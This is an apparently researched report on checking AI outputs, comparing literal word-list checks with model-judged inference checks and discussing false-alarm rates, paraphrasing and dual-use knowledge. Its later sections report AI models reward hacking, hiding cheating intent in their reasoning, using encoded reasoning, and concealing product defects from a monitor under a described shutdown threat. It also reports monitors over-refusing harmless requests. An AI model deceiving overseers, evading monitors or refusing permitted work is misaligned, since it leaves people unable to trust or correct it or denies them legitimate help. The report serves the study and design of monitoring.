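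Even a model that met the standard could use encoded reasoning on rare occasions, and a test of average performance would not detect this. The standard is more useful against sabotage that a model must repeat many times, such as subtly spoiling many research papers. If that takes careful encoded reasoning, spot checks with and without rewording should produce different results. The choice of paraphraser is also a problem, since a weak model may miss things and a copy of the suspect model may cooperate with it.

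It isn't clear how close current models come to the standard. Sheffield and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed hedging words. In an exploratory trial, Roger found that asking a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no rewording, reduced its accuracy by 7%. A developer would need to distinguish this disruption from a real dependence on wording, perhaps by first training the model to work with interruptions.

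Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more encouraging evidence. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the base model performed about equally well whether it was trained on original or reworded reasoning. But this is the same paraphrase-and-train test, so the equal scores have the same two possible explanations. They don't show that the finished model would perform as well if a paraphraser reworded its reasoning as it worked. Sheffield and colleagues encourage companies to measure this directly, but leave it out of their main definition because nobody can check it before training a model.

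### Reword first, then judge

Rewording changes how a text is worded but not what it means, so it can disrupt a code hidden in the wording that no monitor would recognise. An operator still needs to check what a recipient could infer from the meaning.

Some paraphrasers come closer to judging the text. Roger and Greenblatt also tested a version that was given the user's question and kept only the information relevant to answering it. At the hotel, this might remove the mention of the butterfly champion from a reply about the pool's opening hours, since the caller asked only for the time. It would help much less when someone asks whether Ms Rao is staying, because the relevant information is then what the hotel wants to withhold. A paraphraser rewriting for clarity might even replace "her room" with "Ms Rao's room".

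The inference check should therefore come after the paraphraser and judge the version that the caller will receive. It may then also catch disclosures that the rewording introduced. The operator should keep the original too, because its wording may be the only evidence that someone was using a code.

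## When is a literal check the better choice?

An operator that rewords its replies still needs a model to judge what they mean, and that model can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Checking only what the text says avoids much of this uncertainty. A literal check misses hints such as "her room", but the operator also has to consider users' need to know what the assistant will refuse and the work of handling false alarms.

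### Knowing the rule in advance

Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature fixes its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving "too fast for the conditions" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was too fast. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use, since each person has to interpret them before acting and an adjudicator has to interpret them again. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can more easily find out what it requires.

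A published list of forbidden phrases is a rule, so a developer who builds a booking service on the hotel's assistant can run its standard messages through the list before launch and change the ones that fail. An inference check is closer to a standard, because the developer may not know which messages reveal too much until the monitor has judged them. The hotel also writes its list only once, while an inference check needs a new estimate for every reply. High volume therefore favours the list, as long as the forbidden items keep appearing in the same form, as room numbers do. A list would not catch every hint at the butterfly champion, because nobody could write down all the possible wordings.

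Kaplow distinguishes how complex a law is from whether its content is fixed before or after people act. An inference check is complex, but its operator can decide much of its content beforehand. The hotel could publish a description of the reader it assumes, the kinds of fact it protects and some sample replies with their verdicts, much as the ICO does with its motivated intruder. This would make the check more predictable, provided the model applies the published test as written.

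Models often don't apply a criterion as written. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to judge texts by one criterion at a time: offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, or instructions that somebody could follow. Among comments from news websites that met the intent criterion, GPT-5.2 found only 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25%. Under the wording criterion, the models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language that the criterion explicitly excluded. When the intent and instructions criteria called for different verdicts on the same text, the models often gave the same verdict for both. The correct answers are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues derived them from another model's scores and had people check only a sample. Even so, a developer who read the criterion would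 have had trouble predicting the verdict.

### What a person can contest

A block is easier to dispute when the check is literal. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to write a newsletter item about the hotel's rose garden while a Ms Rose is staying, and the literal check blocks it. The employee can point to the word, and the manager can see that it means a flower and correct the list. If an inference check blocks an invitation to watch the morning butterfly training, the employee has to convince the manager that readers neither of them has met won't recognise the champion. The manager could test this by showing the item to several readers who haven't seen the guest list, but that takes much longer than looking up a word.

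Explaining the verdict can disclose the secret. The hotel would have to tell the employee that the invitation reveals Ms Rao's stay, which the employee may not be entitled to know. The problem is milder with a list, because the hotel can announce that it blocks guests' names even though it can't publish them.

The model's explanation may not help either. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT models why they had flagged harmless online comments as toxic, and got stock phrases. One answer was that "Can you read?" was toxic because the writer probably meant to belittle someone's intelligence, to which the writer could only reply that they had meant something else.

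How much this matters depends on what the operator does with the monitor's verdict. A caller who doesn't get an answer about the pool can call again and speak to a person. Someone who loses an account because of what a model thinks their messages imply needs a reason they can check, so an operator should not impose that penalty based on an inference alone.

### When nearly every flag is wrong

When harmful exchanges are rare, even a monitor far more accurate than Fairoze and colleagues' trained reader raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, give the formula for the share of flags that are right, where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

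share right = (d × π) / (d × π + f × (1 − π))

The monitor raises 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its flags are right. A reviewer would have to read about twelve flagged exchanges, on average, to find a harmful one. If half of the exchanges were harmful, as in many tests, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be right. Pramod and colleagues avoid the popular F1 summary score because it depends on how common harm is in the test.

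False alarms also outnumber correct flags in citation checking, even though the base rate is much higher. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of the references in papers submitted to a conference were faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms, so a flag would raise the chance that a reference was faulty only from 2% to 4%. At a base rate of 1% to 2%, even the best tool tested would raise four or five false alarms for each faulty reference it found.

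The formula applies to literal checks too. They have a clear advantage for distinctive strings but may do worse than a model on ordinary words. A booking reference of ten random characters almost never appears by chance, so nearly every match is a real leak, however rare leaks are. But if 0.5% of the hotel's replies mention the rose garden, adding Ms Rose's surname to the strings the check looks for would produce 5,000 more false flags per million replies.

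A second stage that re-examines only what the first one flagged can help a great deal. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that if the two stages err independently, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false alarm rates. Suppose the second stage confirms 90% of the harmful exchanges it sees and 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows what happens if it judges independently, or simply repeats the first stage's verdict on some of the flagged exchanges:

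| Second stage | True flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Judges every flag independently | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Repeats the first verdict on half of the flags | about 86 | 505 | 14% |
| Repeats the first verdict on all of them | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

An independent second stage removes 990 false flags, along with nine true ones. If it repeats half of the first stage's verdicts, most of that benefit disappears.

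Two language models are unlikely to be fully independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. With that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions. Both kinds made mistakes in the same places, so combining them in a cascade brought only small gains.

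The second stage should therefore use a different kind of evidence. For the hotel, it could use control replies generated without the guest's booking, which don't depend on another model's opinion of the text. A person could also review the flags. About 1,100 flags per million exchanges is manageable for a hotel chain, but a service with a billion exchanges would produce over a million flags.

### Harm that isn't on the page

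A false alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic for a model that looks for unstated meaning. Srivastav and colleagues tested how well models could detect hidden intentions, such as promoting a product in apparently neutral advice or playing on a user's fears. Half of the replies had such an intention. The judge looked for a named type of manipulation in one setting and for any kind of manipulation in the other.

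| Judge | Type named: false alarms | Type named: misses | Any type: false alarms | Any type: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |

When the type of manipulation was not named, Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless replies, while o3 missed half of the real cases. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative replies. If 100 replies in a million were manipulative, GPT-5.4 would find 73 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 others. Some apparent false alarms contained a different kind of manipulation from the one the researchers had planted, but Srivastav and colleagues also found genuine false alarms.

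An operator can choose whether to accept more false alarms or more misses, but usually can't reduce both just by changing models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same set of about 1,400 items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. In general, models with fewer false alarms missed more harmful items. Setting aside the items a model was least confident about for review lowered the error rate on the rest, though the size of the improvement varied widely.

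Models can also invent a context that makes a harmless text look harmful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged had no offensive words, and GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are." When the researchers asked models to imagine who had written a harmless comment and why, the models brought up politics, conspiracies and arguments more for comments they had wrongly flagged than for comments they had passed. All of these models are now old, and the larger ones made fewer mistakes. But an inference check asks a model to imagine a reader, which gives it more chances to make this kind of error.

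Some evidence is more favourable to model judges. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a review of its false alarms, which found that many of the flagged texts arguably deserved a flag, so the test's labels overstated the error rate. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged only 4.8% of harmless prompts chosen for their alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), a monitor based on Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged two of 193 sound chains of reasoning, or about 1%. These are good results on difficult material, but a 1% rate on ordinary traffic would still mean 10,000 false flags per million.

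A literal check would also make many of these mistakes, because they come from reacting to words. *GLiGuard* flagged figurative uses of "punish" and "burn it down", which a list of violent phrases would also flag. Reacting to words causes misses too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) presented the same 647 requests at three levels of bluntness. Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard, flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the mildest, although the intent was the same. Over-reading is therefore a reason to tell the judge exactly what to look for, as in the setting where the judges knew the type of manipulation, but not a general reason to go back to literal checks.

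### What blocking inferences costs honest readers

Some of the harm to honest users would remain even if the monitor never made a mistake. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that limiting how much forbidden information people can infer from a model's answers must also make the model less useful.

Dual-use knowledge serves both good and bad purposes. A hospital needs to know how an infection spreads to protect its patients, and the same facts would help someone who wanted to spread it. Usable information depends on what readers know and can do, not on what they intend. If a nurse and an attacker start with the same knowledge and skills, an explanation teaches them the same amount, so a monitor that judges only the text can't withhold it from one and give it to the other.

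A check on wording avoids this problem only by allowing answers from which readers can infer the protected information. If the hospital's assistant couldn't name the infection, the nurse and the attacker could both still learn what it was from an answer that described it in other words. A broader list that blocked every mention of infection would frustrate the nurse too. Operators can reduce the problem by blocking only what an answer adds to information the reader could easily find elsewhere, or by verifying who the reader is and giving hospital staff fuller answers.

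This drawback is unavoidable, unlike the mistakes of a weak monitor. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's early classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26% of those in an expert-level one. Larger classifiers that were equally resistant to misuse generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones misinterpreted the chemistry.

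Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic relaxed its monitor, cutting the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Better classification can restore access to harmless biology, but in those dual-use fields the company still has to choose between giving honest researchers access and blocking the rare attacker.

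### Watching a model and training it

So far, this report has assumed that the monitor's verdict only determines whether a text reaches the recipient. If a developer also trains the model on those verdicts, the model may learn to hide unwanted behaviour instead of dropping it.

OpenAI studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a reward without doing the task. Its reasoning models often stated openly that they intended to cheat, so another model could catch them by reading their chains of thought. But under strong, direct supervision of the chain of thought, models could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that, in earlier work, forbidding any mention of one specific kind of cheating also led models to obscure their reasoning about it.

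*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (2025) found that penalising a model's outputs can make its chain of thought less informative, even when training is applied only to the final output. It proposes two mechanisms. First, the same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit of avoiding a subject in one can spread to the other. Second, reasoning that looks harmless tends to lead to an answer that looks harmless, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that style of reasoning. If the hotel trained its assistant never to reveal guests, the assistant might stop mentioning Ms Rao in its chain of thought, and a monitor could no longer see that it had looked up her booking.

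Early in training, an inference check would probably work better than a literal one. A model can satisfy a ban on the phrase "is staying with us" by writing "has a room here", but a check that simulates the caller would penalise both. As training continues, though, the disclosures that survive are the ones the simulated reader can't detect. A capable reader may still understand a model trained against a word list, whereas training against a strong inference check could favour hints or codes that no available monitor can follow. In a mild version of this, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's rewriting model learned to mislead the particular reader used in its training, although a stronger reader still recovered the fact.

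A developer that trains on any check should therefore measure the result with a different check that is kept out of training, preferably one based on a more capable reader. It should also control how its logs are used. If the hotel saves the replies that passed its monitor and later trains a new assistant on them, the monitor's verdicts become a training signal even though nobody planned it.

Monitoring can also affect a model's behavior if the model learns about the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduced an experiment in which an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on invented documents. Some taught it to conceal product defects from customers, and others described a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if the monitor detected concealment. The documents included no examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody rewarded the model for disguising it.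 The model still denied the defect in 55.6% of the test conversations where the product had one, and a monitor that read its reasoning detected only 39.5% of these deceptions. Further training designed to make the reasoning more informative increased both the model's honesty about defects and the share of deceptions detected. A developer who notices the damage can therefore repair it at least partly.

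### Which check for which task

An operator can list the facts it wants to protect, rather than specific words, and have a model judge whether a text discloses them. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested a judge that had an explicit list of protected items for each task. The judge agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 157 items, and the study attributes much of this to the clarity of the lists and to the judge having to refer to the leaked content itself. The operator can publish the kinds of fact on such a list, and a user can dispute whether one of them belongs there. Agreement may be lower for facts that a reader has to piece together.

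Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, and for personal data a model shouldn't do this alone. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) argues that current models can't reliably judge on their own which disclosures are appropriate. The paper's judge agreed more closely with other judges and with carefully checked labels when it had several people's views on what was sensitive or necessary in the same situation.

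A literal check comes first in the table when the operator knows the exact string, because most leaks in Kim and colleagues' rewritten records were verbatim.

| Task | Check or combination | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known secrets, such as booking references or guests' names | A literal check on every reply, plus an inference check when the conversation concerns a protected fact | Distinctive strings cause few false alarms, but a search can't find hints |
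| Personal data | A literal check for identifiers, then an inference check with a list of sensitive facts that people have approved and a stated recipient | The same fact may be proper for one recipient and not for another |
| Hazardous knowledge | An exchange classifier with published categories, then a second stage that relies on different evidence | Real cases are rare, and wording alone does not separate dangerous help from ordinary science |
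| Model reasoning | A meaning or inference check that only watches, plus periodic tests for hidden codes | Training against the check can teach the model to hide what the check looks for |
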